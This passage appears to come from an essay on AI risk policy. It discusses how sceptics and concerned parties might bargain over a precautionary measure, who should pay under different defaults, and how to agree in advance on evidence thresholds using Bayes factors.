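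Bargaining therefore gives the most influence to those who have the most to protect and can afford to pay, whether or not they know anything about AI. People not yet born have a great deal at stake in an existential catastrophe but can't pay. The sceptics would also have a reason to exaggerate their doubts to get a larger payment. If the sceptics are the companies building the systems, many people would object to paying them to be careful. The group could reverse the payments by making the measure the default, so that anyone who wanted to drop it had to compensate the others. In this simple case the measure would go ahead under either default, but the default would determine who pays.

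A group can also agree in advance on what evidence would trigger the measure. The median sceptic would support it after shared evidence with a Bayes factor of 17, which would raise their estimate from 0.12% to the 2% threshold. The group would still have to agree on what counts as such evidence. Blake, the sceptic whose forecasts gave the discovery of dangerous abilities a Bayes factor of only about 1.1, would need roughly 25 independent findings of that strength to get from 0.2% to 2%. Yael, his concerned counterpart, was already far above the threshold, so the two would have to bargain over the trigger too.
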